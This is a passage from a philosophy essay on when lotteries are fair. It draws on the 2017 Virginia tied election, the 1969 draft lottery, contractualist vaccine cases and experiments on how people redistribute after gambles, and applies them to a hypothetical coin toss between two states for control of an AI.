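George Sher's "What Makes a Lottery Fair?" (1980) concerns people with equal claims to a good they cannot divide. The political theorist Peter Stone reads him as holding that a lottery's fairness depends on whether the people with the strongest claims would agree to it if asked, whether or not anyone asks them. This prevents one stubborn person from spoiling a fair draw, but it requires us to know who has the strongest claims. Simonds's main complaint was that she and Yancey did not have equal claims, because she had won by one vote.

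### Was it really a tie?

Even a perfectly random draw cannot resolve that complaint. If the judges should have left the disputed ballot out, the draw gave Simonds only an even chance of winning a seat that was already hers. Henning makes a related point against people who favour lotteries because they keep bias out of a decision. Someone must first decide that the claims are equal, and he thinks it naive to expect that decision to be free of bias. According to the Post, a Republican-controlled legislature had elected all three judges. That does not show that they were biased, and their reading of the ballot was quite reasonable, since it is hard to see why a voter who wanted Simonds would cross her out. But the board's care with its canisters is not evidence of whether the judges treated the ballot fairly.

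If Yancey had accepted her offer, Simonds would have given up her right to contest the result while still believing that the judges were wrong. People often settle disputes on those terms. When she conceded, she took much the same position without a bargain. She maintained in the Augusta Free Press' *Shelly Simonds will not seek second recount in 94th* that the disputed ballot had undone a proper recount in violation of a court order.

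Another possible error came to light in May 2018. According to Virginia Places, officials had assigned seven apartment buildings to the wrong district, so 26 people who should have voted in the 94th had voted in the neighbouring one. Seventeen of them had previously voted only in Democratic primaries, one had voted in a Republican primary, and eight had voted in neither. Nobody can know how they would have voted, but the mistake may well have cost Simonds the seat. Neither candidate knew about it at the time of the draw, so even if both had promised to accept the result, it would be a stretch to read that promise as covering this kind of error. It may have been too late to do anything about it, though.

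### The capsules of December 1969

The draw itself can also be defective. On 1 December 1969 the United States government held a lottery to decide the order in which it would draft young men, many of them for the war in Vietnam. Officials put the 366 possible birthdays into capsules and drew them one at a time. Men whose birthdays came out early would be drafted first, and nobody had asked them to agree to the lottery.

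Statisticians soon noticed that birthdays late in the year had come out too early. Stephen Fienberg described the likely cause in "Randomization and Social Affairs" (1971). Officials had loaded the capsules month by month and mixed them poorly, so many December dates stayed near the top. The government eventually called men with numbers up to 195. A properly mixed draw would have given each birthday a 53% chance (195/366) of falling in that group, but 26 of the 31 December dates did, compared with 14 of the 31 in January.

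Men challenged the lottery in at least three court cases, and the courts upheld the results as legally binding. So the draft bound men who had never consented, through a draw that most of them would have considered defective. They could still complain about the mixing without having agreed to the draw, because the government had claimed to treat them equally and had not.

A person who has agreed to a draw can make the same complaint. Henning imagines a rescuer who tosses a coin that everyone reasonably believes to be fair. Just before the rescue, scientists report that the coin was heavily biased and that the loser never really had a chance. If the only purpose of the toss was to stop the rescuer from acting on bad motives, it succeeded, and there is no reason to toss again. Yet Henning admits that many people would think the loser had reason to complain.

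The same goes for a hidden bias in the two states' coin. A would not have wronged B by tossing it, but B agreed to give up its claim only if it lost an even toss. If someone discovers the bias before A takes control, A should agree to toss again and would wrong B by insisting on the first result.

Time makes a flawed draw harder to correct. A new draft lottery would have given men born in December a better chance, but it would also have put men who were lucky the first time at risk again, after some had made plans around their high numbers. That may be a reason to let a flawed result stand and compensate the people it harmed, but it does not show that they had no complaint. The tribunal that would hear claims of fraud or duress could also hear claims about a faulty coin, provided A and B had agreed before the toss how to test it.

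### What the loser kept

After losing the draw in Virginia, Simonds kept her legal rights and her vote, and she could go on criticising the judges in public. When she called Yancey to concede, she asked him to support an expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The legislature passed the expansion that May with Republicans still in control of both houses, so losing the draw had not shut her party's aims out of government.

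She also had another chance at the seat in November 2019, when she beat Yancey by 11,563 votes to 8,070, with almost 58% of the vote, according to VPAP's *House of Delegates District 94* (2019). The district had changed by then, so the result does not show that she should have won in 2017. A federal court had ruled that the legislature drew 11 other districts illegally, and the new map cut the Republican share of the 94th from 48% to 41%, by Virginia Places' figures. But the court, which the winners of the draw did not control, had helped keep the next contest open.

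In 2020, the legislature, which now included Simonds, changed the rule under which she had lost. Under the Code of Virginia's *General recount procedures*, a legislative race that is still tied after a recount now goes to a special election. Simonds lost one seat for two years, in an institution where the winners needed votes to govern and had to run again to keep their seats. If B lost a draw for control of an AI, B would lose all say over it, perhaps permanently, and could change the rules only if A allowed it or the agreement had given B that power before the toss.

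## A vaccine that will kill some children: people who were never asked

Simonds chose to run for a seat and could have found out how the law broke ties. Most of the people affected by a draw for an AI would have made no such choice. A and B can sign for themselves, but a child in B or a farmer in a third country has agreed to nothing, like Richard Parker in the lifeboat. A cannot justify the result to these people by saying they agreed, so it needs another justification.

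Philosophers often discuss this using a case from Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), which *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) quotes in full. A virus will kill a million young children unless they are vaccinated, and only one of two vaccines can be produced. The safe vaccine saves every child's life, but the virus will still paralyse one of each child's legs for life. The risky vaccine gives each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it won't work at all and the child will die. Each child's risk is independent of the others', and about 1,000 children will die. In Frick's version the virus kills them, but in some later writers' versions the vaccine does.

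Frick contrasts this with a vaccine that will certainly fail for 1,000 children because of a peculiarity in their genes. The government already has these children's names. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) adds a version in which doctors have tested every child and found exactly 1,000 with the fatal genes, but a computer failure has destroyed the record of who they are.

| Vaccine | Result | What anyone can know beforehand |
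|---|---|---|
| Safe | All live, each with a paralysed leg | Everything |
| Risky | About 1,000 die | Each child's odds, but not who will die |
| Known victims | Exactly 1,000 die | Who will die |
| Hidden victims | Exactly 1,000 die | That genes have already settled who will die, but not who they are |

### One child at a time

Frick thinks the government should choose the risky vaccine over the safe one, and he argues for this by considering a single child, Clara. Rüger assigns a value of 10 to a life in full health, 8 to a life with a paralysed leg, and 0 to death. The safe vaccine is then worth 8 to Clara and the risky one is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so someone who cared only about Clara would choose the risky one. It would still be better for her unless a paralysed leg took away less than a thousandth of the value of a healthy life.

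The same is true of every other child, so the government can treat its decision as a million separate choices like Clara's. It can tell the parents of any child who dies that it did what was best for that child, given what anyone knew. It could not have said this to anybody if it had chosen the safe vaccine. This reasoning is ex ante contractualism, which measures each person's complaint by her prospects. This view rules out the vaccine with known victims, because 1,000 children can expect 0 from that vaccine and 8 from the safe one.

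Ex post contractualists measure complaints by what eventually happens to people. Sophia Reibetanz defended this approach in "Contractualism and Aggregation" (1998) with a case that Suikkanen retells. A hundred labourers are about to work in a field that contains one unexploded mine, which is certain to injure one of them seriously. Only you can remove it, but you will catch pneumonia if you do, which is a tenth as bad as the injury. On the ex ante view, each labourer's complaint is a hundredth of the injury, or a tenth as strong as yours, so you may leave the mine where it is. Reibetanz thinks this is wrong, because we know that the mine will injure somebody, and not knowing who it will be is no reason to discount his complaint.

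The risky vaccine is almost as certain to have victims. It will very probably kill between 900 and 1,100 children, and the chance that every child lives is less than 1 in 10^430. On the ex post view, a child who dies will have a stronger complaint than any child with a paralysed leg, so the government must choose the safe vaccine.

Frick replies that if Clara were the only child, she would have no complaint about receiving the risky vaccine, even if it failed. Adding 999,999 children who face the same choice changes nothing for her. Some child is now certain to die, but no particular child is. Frick argues that treating Clara's complaint as stronger for this reason means adding up different people's risks, which contractualism was supposed to avoid.

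This reply is persuasive about the vaccine but doesn't justify the ex ante verdict on the mine. Every child has better prospects with the risky vaccine, whereas with the mine in the field, you gain by staying in bed and the labourers bear the risk. So we can reject Frick's way of weighing complaints when people's prospects conflict, and still accept that a risk is easier to justify when it improves the prospects of everyone who bears it.

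The ex post view also seems to forbid too much, including aviation and bridge building. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

The ex ante view may permit too much. Scanlon once objected that it would allow a rule under which the state picks a few people at random and forces them to undergo dangerous medical experiments. The rule might be in everyone's interest in advance, since each person would probably benefit from the research and probably not be picked. Frick answers that we must divide such a rule into stages and be able to justify each stage when it comes. Once the state has picked someone, it can no longer justify the experiment to her by saying that it is in her interest.

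His answer matters a good deal for a draw. The government has nothing more to do to the children once they have had the vaccine, but A will go on choosing what to do with the AI for years after the toss. Even if the toss improved the prospects of every citizen of B, A would still have to justify what it later did to them.

### The children who were already doomed

The vaccine with hidden victims is harder for Frick. No parent knows whether her child has the fatal genes, so each child's prospects still appear to be worth 9.99. Frick discusses a similar case in which a test could identify the doomed children but would cost too much. He thinks the government could justify that vaccine to everyone.

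Rüger finds it hard to believe that a broken database could make such a difference. He imagines a villain with 26 hostages in glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of thicker glass. The villain will shoot either at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, scarring the hostages and lowering each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. You must choose which. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. Shooting at that box then gives each hostage an expected well-being of about 9.62, compared with about 9.52 for shooting at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

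Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, keeps the ex ante view but gives the hidden victims a full complaint. He points out that "the child with the fatal genes" refers to a particular person who faces certain death, even if nobody knows her name. If who will die is not yet settled, there is no such person, so everyone's complaint should be weaker the less likely they are to die. On his account, the risky vaccine is acceptable but the one with hidden victims is not.

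Steuwer also describes a doctor who must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases, and the doctor doesn't know who has which. The doctor does know that what helps one will harm the other. Yet because each is equally likely to have either disease, their prospects look the same and their interests seem to agree. Ossenkopp (2026), in *Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them*, makes a similar point about a vaccine that kills anyone with a certain gene. If exactly ten people have the gene, there is a real conflict between their interests and everyone else's, which the ex ante view doesn't address.

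### "You could easily have won"

Spiekermann (2022) argues in *Good reasons for losers* that equal chances are not enough, and that we should also be able to tell the loser truthfully that she could easily have won.

A coin toss passes this test, because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have reversed it. Spiekermann contrasts it with giving a scarce good to whichever of two people was conceived on an even date. If neither knows their date of conception, both may think they have an equal chance. But a different date would almost certainly have produced a different person, so the loser could not have won. A method can also fail the test when the loser would have existed either way. Suppose an official settles a dispute between two fifty-year-olds by looking up numbers from an old lottery that once assigned students to universities. With a different number, the loser would have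 studied in another city and might have become a very different man.

The doomed children fail the test for the same reason as the person conceived on the wrong date. They would have needed different genes to survive, and Spiekermann holds that children with different genes would have been different children. That seems too strong if only one gene is responsible, since a chance mutation could have spared Clara and left her otherwise the same girl. It might be better to base the test on timing, because by the time the government chose the vaccine, nothing could still happen that would make it work for Clara.

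Frick doubts that any of this matters to the person who loses. He sees no selfish reason to prefer a ticket for a lottery that hasn't been drawn over a scratch card with the same odds, even though the card is already a winner or a loser. Spiekermann replies that the buyer could have picked another card, but the children the vaccine will kill could not have picked other genes. He also thinks that giving people a chance that is real for them as they are shows them respect and spares them from learning later that they never had one.

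That is a good reason to prefer an open draw to a closed one when both are available. It doesn't show that anyone is permitted to hold the draw. A kidnapper who spins a wheel to decide which hostage to shoot can truthfully tell the victim that she could easily have lived. Spiekermann treats being able to say this as only one mark of a good reason.

### What people would have agreed to

The government might instead say that the children would have agreed to the risky vaccine if they had been old enough to understand it. Dworkin criticised arguments of this kind in "The Original Position" (1973), an essay on Rawls. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold his painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that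 he would have accepted that price on Monday.

But Dworkin also gave an example in which an imaginary agreement helps. Two people playing poker discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand. The other refuses because he is winning, although he would surely have accepted this rule if someone had suggested it before the game. He hasn't broken an agreement, since he never made one. But asking what he would have accepted shows that abandoning the hand is fair and that he objects only because of the cards he is holding.

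So hypothetical consent can help justify a decision, but it doesn't waive anyone's claims. This fits contractualism, under which, as Steuwer says, an act must be justifiable to people, whether or not anyone has actually justified it to them. If the risky vaccine fails Clara, her parents may have to accept that the government chose well, but they haven't given up any claim to help afterwards. Since 1988, a US programme has paid people injured by certain vaccines without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

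The answer also depends on how much we imagine people knowing. All the parents might accept the vaccine with hidden victims if we asked them today, but 1,000 families would refuse if they could first see their children's genes. Hypothetical consent gives us no reason to choose one question over the other. If we choose to ask before the parents see the genes because that is fairer, our justification rests on fairness rather than consent. Henning raised the same objection to the ideal consent account of lotteries.

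There may be no single answer to what B's citizens would want. Some would risk almost anything for the growth expected from A's AI, and others would refuse the toss at any odds. In Simmons's case, the doctors can be fairly sure that the injured man would want them to treat him.

### What a government may stake

A could say that B's citizens did agree, through their government. Governments bind people who never signed anything, including people not yet born, when they borrow money or give up territory. Under the Vienna Convention, a state cannot escape a treaty because its envoys broke its own rules about who may sign, unless the breach was obvious and the rule was fundamentally important. The convention does void any treaty that conflicts with a few basic norms, such as the ban on slavery. If B's envoys had proper authority, A would probably win the legal argument.

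The moral argument is harder for A, because people normally give representatives powers that they can take back. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, notes that legislatures can delegate to central banks and regulators because they can monitor them, judge their performance and revoke their powers. A fiduciary, who holds authority on other people's behalf, need not be chosen by them but must act in their interest, and the arrangement must remain revocable. Rost is discussing whether a superintelligent system could govern, but the same conditions apply to B's envoys. B's parliament can't recover what the envoys lost in the toss by dismissing them afterward.

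In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued that a father may accept terms for his children's safety and welfare while they are young, but may not give them away irrevocably and without conditions. In *Hojnowski v. Vans Skate Park* (2006), New Jersey's supreme court considered a form that a mother had signed before her twelve-year-old son broke his leg at a skate park. The court held that she could agree on his behalf to take any dispute to an arbitrator instead of a court, but could not sign away his right to compensation for the park's negligence.

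A similar limit would suit B's government. The government could let a coin toss decide whose aims the AI serves, at least while B keeps the means to govern itself, but it could not waive its citizens' claims against A for later harms or risk future citizens' power to make their own laws. If losing the toss would in practice take that power away, the government had no right to agree to the toss, however carefully it negotiated.

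A referendum would help, because people who voted for the toss could hardly say that nobody had asked them. It would do less for those who voted against the toss and nothing for children. Part of the usual reason for accepting defeat in a vote is that the losers can try again, as Simonds did in 2019, but they could not do so after a permanent draw.

### People outside the agreement

Citizens of A and B at least have governments that took part in the agreement. Suppose a third state, C, will get 2 from the AI whoever wins the toss, and would have kept 5 if A and B had left the AI switched off. C had no chance of winning, however fair the coin is, and the agreement between A and B does not alone give C a reason to accept the result. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot create obligations for a third state without its consent, but an AI could do C a great deal of harm without creating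 any legal obligations.

If A and B would otherwise race, and the race would leave C with 1, the toss is better for C. C then has only a weak complaint about the toss, but it can still object that A and B gave it a choice between two bad outcomes and no part in the talks. A guaranteed share for C, or a veto over uses of the AI on its territory, would answer that objection better than the fairness of the coin does.

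People who do not yet exist raise a stranger problem. If A wins, faster growth will change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed if B had won. Spiekermann doesn't discuss this case, but his reasoning about conception seems to imply that the toss would have given these people no chance of living under B's aims, because if B had won, other people would have existed instead.

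It is equally hard to say that they lost. If their lives are worth living, A's victory has not made them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). As the philosopher Corey Katz reports, some contractualists respond that moral principles concern types of people, such as children or strangers, and that breaking one wrongs whichever person it affects. On this view, A can owe the people born in B a say in how they live, whoever they turn out to be. Their complaint would be about how A treats them and would not depend on whether they could have won the toss.

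Animals can't agree to anything or understand a reason for accepting a loss. Scanlon considered whether we might justify principles to trustees who could object on animals' behalf, but neither state's envoys have that job. If faster growth meant many more animals in factory farms, those animals would suffer from a draw in which nobody had bargained for them. Before the toss, A and B could appoint someone to speak for the animals and agree to rule out certain uses of the AI, whichever state wins.

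### Building it without asking

Some people think the wrong comes before any draw, when someone builds such a powerful system at all. Rost reports the argument that developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, is an impermissible imposition without humanity's explicit consent. He cites Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The thought is that people need permission to gamble with everyone else's lives, even if they may gamble with their own.

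Yudkowsky and Soares believe that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If they are right, building it that way fails even the ex ante test, and consent is hardly relevant. The argument from consent matters most to people who think disaster is possible but far from certain and the benefits could be very large.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. Rost puts the number of signatories at more than 133,000. Public buy-in requires much less than every person's consent, which makes it easier to defend as a condition. If each person had a veto, one refusal could stop any project that put others at risk. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism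 Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that principles which refuse to add up harms and benefits would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks. A veto on risk would have much the same effect. Defenders of the ban can answer that superintelligence is not an everyday risk, and that requiring wide support for it doesn't commit them to requiring the same for ordinary risks such as flying.

A stronger reply is that delay also imposes risks on people who were never asked. About 60 million people die each year, and superintelligence might find treatments that would have saved some of them. Nick Bostrom's "Optimal Timing for Superintelligence" (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If the comparison is right, humanity is in much the same position as Frick's children, and refusing the risky option is no more neutral than choosing it.

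The comparison with a vaccine is inexact because people's prospects differ. Suppose that success would give everyone alive 100 more years, failure would kill everyone at once, and never building the system would leave people with the years they now expect. A woman who expects 5 more years does better on average with the system if the risk of failure is below 95%. A child who expects 70 more does better only if it is below 30%. At a 50% risk, building the system is a good bet for the woman but a bad one for the child, so no one can truthfully tell them both that it was in their interest. If ten years of research would greatly reduce the risk, waiting would help the child, but the woman would probably be dead by then.

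So both policies impose something on other people, but that doesn't make them morally equal. People who delay may fail to save the woman, while people who build may kill the child, and most of us think killing needs a stronger justification. A delay can also end at any time, though too late for those who die during it, whereas if building goes wrong, it may be impossible to reverse.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery also provides an argument for asking people first. A surgeon who is sure that an operation is in a patient's interest still needs her permission if she is able to give it. Frick's children were too young to decide, but governments could ask most adults about superintelligence. They couldn't honour every answer, though. A surgeon can respect one patient's refusal and still treat the next, but either everyone faces the risks of superintelligence or nobody gets its benefits. People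 would therefore have to decide collectively, and those who lost the vote would have to live with a risk, or a delay, that they had rejected.

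## Experiments on risk-taking: do people hold losers to their gamble?

Whether B stays peaceful after losing the toss depends partly on what its citizens and allies think winners owe losers. If they believe that a gamble binds whoever loses it, A will need little force to keep the AI, but B will find support for reopening the agreement if they think winners ought to share. Economists study such beliefs by letting people redistribute money after someone has taken a risk and lost.

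These experiments are evidence about what people accept, and so about whether a losing party is likely to honour a draw. They can't settle whether the loser's complaint is sound, because even a large majority who thought B had nothing to complain of could be wrong about what A owed B.

### A lottery or a safe payment

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) asked whether people judge risk-taking by the opportunities everyone had beforehand or by what each person ended up with. According to the 2010 working paper, their subjects were 119 students at a Norwegian business school, who earned an average of 472 kroner, or about $75. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them to be stakeholders, who gambled and then divided money, and the other 41 to be spectators, who only divided it.

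Each stakeholder made four choices between a safe payment and a lottery with an even chance of 800 kroner or nothing. The safe payment was 400, 300, 200 or 25 kroner. Nobody took the 25, five people took the 200, 28 took the 300 and 71 took the 400, which equalled the lottery's average return. This suggests that few of these students liked risk for its own sake. Most gambled because the lottery paid more on average than the safe payment, which is also why A and B would toss a coin.

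The experimenters then paired each stakeholder in turn with eight others who had faced the same choice. They pooled the pair's earnings and let the stakeholder divide them. Spectators, who were paid a fixed fee, made eight such divisions between other people. Everyone knew what both members of a pair had chosen and how it had turned out.

When a lucky gambler was paired with an unlucky one, spectators split the money equally in more than 40% of cases. When a gambler was paired with someone who had chosen the safe payment, they did so in only about 20%. Cappelen and colleagues explain the pattern with three views of fairness. The ex ante view is that people should keep what they have because they all had the same opportunities. The ex post view is that they should share equally whatever happened. Choice egalitarians split the money equally between people who made the same choice, but let people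 who chose differently keep their own earnings. The table shows how the money would be divided under each view when the safe payment was 300 kroner.

| View | Lucky gambler (800) and unlucky gambler (0) | Unlucky gambler (0) and cautious person (300) | Estimated share of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | 800 and 0 | 0 and 300 | 42% |
| Choice egalitarian | 400 and 400 | 0 and 300 | 29% |
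| Ex post | 400 and 400 | 150 and 150 | 29% |

The last column comes from a statistical model, because stakeholders cared about money as well as fairness. In the model, a stakeholder who divides a pool of X kroner takes

y = F + (γ/β)X

or the whole pool, if that is less. F is the amount she considers fair for herself, and γ/β measures how much money matters to her compared with fairness. Someone who thinks that half of 800 kroner is fair, and whose ratio is 0.1, takes 480. The views imply different values of F for different pairs, so a person's eight divisions are evidence of which view she holds, unless she takes everything every time.

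The ex ante view, which would leave the unlucky gambler with nothing, is the most common single view, but an estimated 58% of participants hold one of the other two, and both would give him half. The standard error is about six percentage points, so they may not be a true majority. The ex ante view's estimated share is about 50% among participants on the right and 31% among those on the left, and most of these business students placed themselves right of centre.

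A and B resemble the two gamblers in that both chose to toss, but each student gambled alone, against the experimenters, and had not promised another student that the loser would get nothing. Markovits's defence of Wes's winnings appeals to the terms two gamblers chose, so it doesn't apply to the students. Someone who would share the money between two students might still hold B to a signed agreement.

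Stakeholders and spectators held the three views in nearly the same proportions but behaved very differently. Stakeholders split the money equally in only about 20% of cases, and in most of the rest they took everything. These figures combine lucky and unlucky stakeholders, so some stakeholders had presumably gambled, lost, and then used their power over the pool to reverse the result. A therefore couldn't rely on B's sense of fairness to stop B from taking the AI back if B were able to, and B couldn't rely on A's to get a share of it. If the states want the loser to get something, they should write it into the agreement.

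### Choices that change nothing

Spectators in *Just Luck* gave the unlucky gambler about a third of the pool, on average, whether he had turned down 300, 200 or 25 kroner. They showed no sign of sharing the view, held by many of the philosophers discussed earlier, that a choice counts for less if the alternatives were very bad. But with only 18 to 41 decisions at each level, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

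Cappelen, Fest and colleagues (2022) examined the point with a much larger sample in *Choice and Personal Responsibility*. They drew on Vallentyne, who holds that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she could have changed its likelihood by choosing differently and could have avoided it without unreasonable cost. They designed one choice that failed the first condition and another that failed the second.

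In the laboratory experiment, described in a 2018 manuscript of the study, 422 Norwegian students unscrambled sentences for half an hour. The colour of a ball, yellow or green, then determined whether each student earned 800 kroner or nothing. One group made no choice. Another chose the winning colour, which did not affect their chances. A third chose between the lottery and a payment of 25 kroner, which hardly anyone would take. Each student then decided how much of a winner's 800 kroner to transfer to a loser from the same group.

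The researchers repeated the experiment online with 5,757 spectators from the general Norwegian population. These spectators divided money between workers on an American online job platform, who had earned either $8 or nothing.

| What the workers had chosen | Students who split equally | Online spectators who split equally | Online spectators who gave the loser nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 78% | 5% |
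| A colour | 42% | 61% | 11% |
| The lottery over a token payment | 47% | 58% | 17% |

So people had less sympathy for a loser who had made a choice, even when that choice gave him no reason to act differently. Cappelen and colleagues measured the remaining inequality as the gap between the two workers' incomes divided by their combined income. Online, letting the workers pick a colour raised it by 81%, and offering them the token payment raised it by 128%. In another version, a worker who refused the lottery would have had to pay 25 cents, and inequality was still 148% higher than when workers made no choice.

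Confusion doesn't seem to explain this. About 82% of the online spectators who judged workers who had chosen a colour said the workers had no control over their earnings, almost exactly the same proportion as when there was no choice. The effect was much the same among spectators who gave that answer. It was no weaker among people who did well on a short test of whether they stop to correct a tempting wrong answer. Many people apparently think it matters that someone chose, even when they can see that the choice made no difference.

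Unlike Butt, many spectators seem to think that two gamblers' choices of color can justify inequality between them. They may have noticed something that philosophers have missed. But Hyams's famine argument doesn't support them, because it covers only losses that a choice could be expected to cause, and picking yellow over green couldn't be expected to cause any.

The lesson for the two states is that bystanders may side with A because B agreed to the draw, even if B's only alternative was ruin. B's envoys should not expect outsiders to examine how good B's options were first. Still, 58% of the online spectators split the money equally after the forced choice, so the loser's choice reduced support for him but did not eliminate it.

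### Responsibility that spreads

People may also hold a gambler responsible for losses that had nothing to do with the gamble. In the experiment reported in *Luck, choice and responsibility* (Mollerstrom, Reme and Sørensen, 2015), two people could partly insure themselves against bad luck, but some bad luck was beyond their control. For each of 11 possible situations, spectators decided whether to equalise the pair's earnings. Some always equalised and some never did. Many of the others made their help for uncontrollable bad luck depend on how the person had dealt with the risk she could control, even though the two kinds of luck were independent.

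Tinghög, Andersson and Västfjäll (2017), in *Are Individuals Luck Egalitarians?*, illustrate this attitude with someone who holds smokers more responsible for poor health than non-smokers, whether or not smoking caused the disease. A similar attitude would be dangerous for B if A later misused the AI, because people who think of B as the state that gambled may be slow to see that this is a separate complaint. (That is an extrapolation, since the spectators were judging bad luck rather than a winner's misconduct.)

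Tinghög and colleagues also compared gambles that people chose with gambles they could not avoid. One group of Swedish students could take 50 kronor or toss a coin for 150 or nothing, while the other group had to toss. Before the coin landed, each student wrote down how she would divide another 100 kronor with a partner who won and with one who lost. Students who had to toss gave more to losers and less to winners than students who had a choice. The difference was smaller when the people dividing the money had not faced the gamble themselves, which Tinghög and colleagues take as a sign of self-serving bias. But even these people were dividing the money between themselves and a partner, so they weren't impartial as the Norwegian spectators were.

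B might also complain that the two sides did not start as equals. Dong, Huang and Lien (2022), in *They Never Had a Chance*, tested whether spectators respond to unequal starting points, though they studied a contest of performance instead of a gamble. Their online experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Two workers studied some material and took a test, and the one with more correct answers received $6 and the other nothing. In one version, a worker's study material left out information essential for the test. In another, a worker had access to only some of the questions.

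Spectators who knew about these handicaps split the money equally more often than spectators who judged a fair contest, though they redistributed less than spectators did when luck alone determined the winner. Dong and colleagues then required other spectators to complete a tedious number-checking task if they wanted to know whether the workers had had equal opportunities. About half declined and judged the result without knowing how it came about. On average, they redistributed about as much as the spectators who did the task.

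People who already know the facts may therefore give B's complaint about its starting position a fair hearing. But most outsiders may not bother to find out whether, for example, A secretly kept working while B held back during the talks, so B would benefit from having an independent body record both sides' positions before the toss.

### Reopening a fair draw

All these experiments involved small sums. In *Just Luck*, bad luck cost a participant at most a prize of about $127, and even the unluckiest stakeholder kept a 100-kroner fee for turning up. No participant in any of the studies suffered a total or permanent loss, such as losing all say over something that would govern the rest of their life. Such a loss might make bystanders more generous, as most people are towards the uninsured driver, but the winner would also have far more to protect. Much of the evidence also comes from Norway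 and Sweden. When Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) gave Americans and Norwegians the same decisions, the Americans accepted more inequality.

People disagree about fairness under risk even before anyone has lost. Cettolin and Riedl (2013), in *Justice under Uncertainty*, had spectators divide money that two people had earned together through equal work. One would receive exactly what the spectator gave him. The other would receive more or less than he was given, depending on chance, but the same amount on average. When neither person faced risk, almost all the spectators split the money equally. When one did, the divisions varied widely, and the person at risk tended to get less the greater his risk. A majority of spectators made choices consistent with some form of equality in prospects, but many others seemed to care about final outcomes or total benefit. So A and B can't assume that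 their citizens would judge the toss by the same standard, even if both populations want it to be fair.

Someone who favours a fair chance beforehand may not stand by the result. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) describes 20 lottery tickets, ten red and ten blue, one of which will win a prize. Two equally deserving households, here called the Lunds and the Bergs, could win it. The Lunds already hold the red tickets, which they did nothing to earn. Asked to allocate the blue ones, most people give all ten to the Bergs, so that each household has a 50% chance.

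Suppose they then learn that the winning ticket is blue. The Bergs are now certain to win. Given a chance to reallocate the blue tickets, most people divide them equally, and each household again has a 50% chance. But the Lunds would have won outright if the winning ticket had been red, so under this pattern their overall chance is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

So two attempts to be fair leave the Bergs with a 25% chance. This was the most common pattern in the experiment, and it did not decline as people gained experience.

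Andreoni and colleagues tested whether people regarded the second decision as a lapse, in which case they should have wanted to prevent it by committing in advance. About 40% preferred to commit, while about 30% preferred to stay flexible. But people who tended to switch were especially likely to want flexibility, and many of those who committed may only have wanted to avoid entering their decision twice. Many people also planned the switch before the draw, instructing the experimenters to redistribute the blue tickets if a blue one won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people most commonly follow a simple rule of treating others equally at each decision, whatever that does to their overall chances.

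Members of a tribunal with power to reopen the two states' toss might likewise approve an even toss, see that A had won everything, and feel that fairness now required another. The experiment is only suggestive evidence of this, since its subjects were dividing other people's chances and the households had not agreed to anything. But if A and B expected a second toss, the first would settle very little. Their agreement should therefore say that losing alone is not a ground for reopening the result. They would need to agree on this before the toss, because the people most inclined to revise a fair draw may also be the least willing to give up the power to do so.
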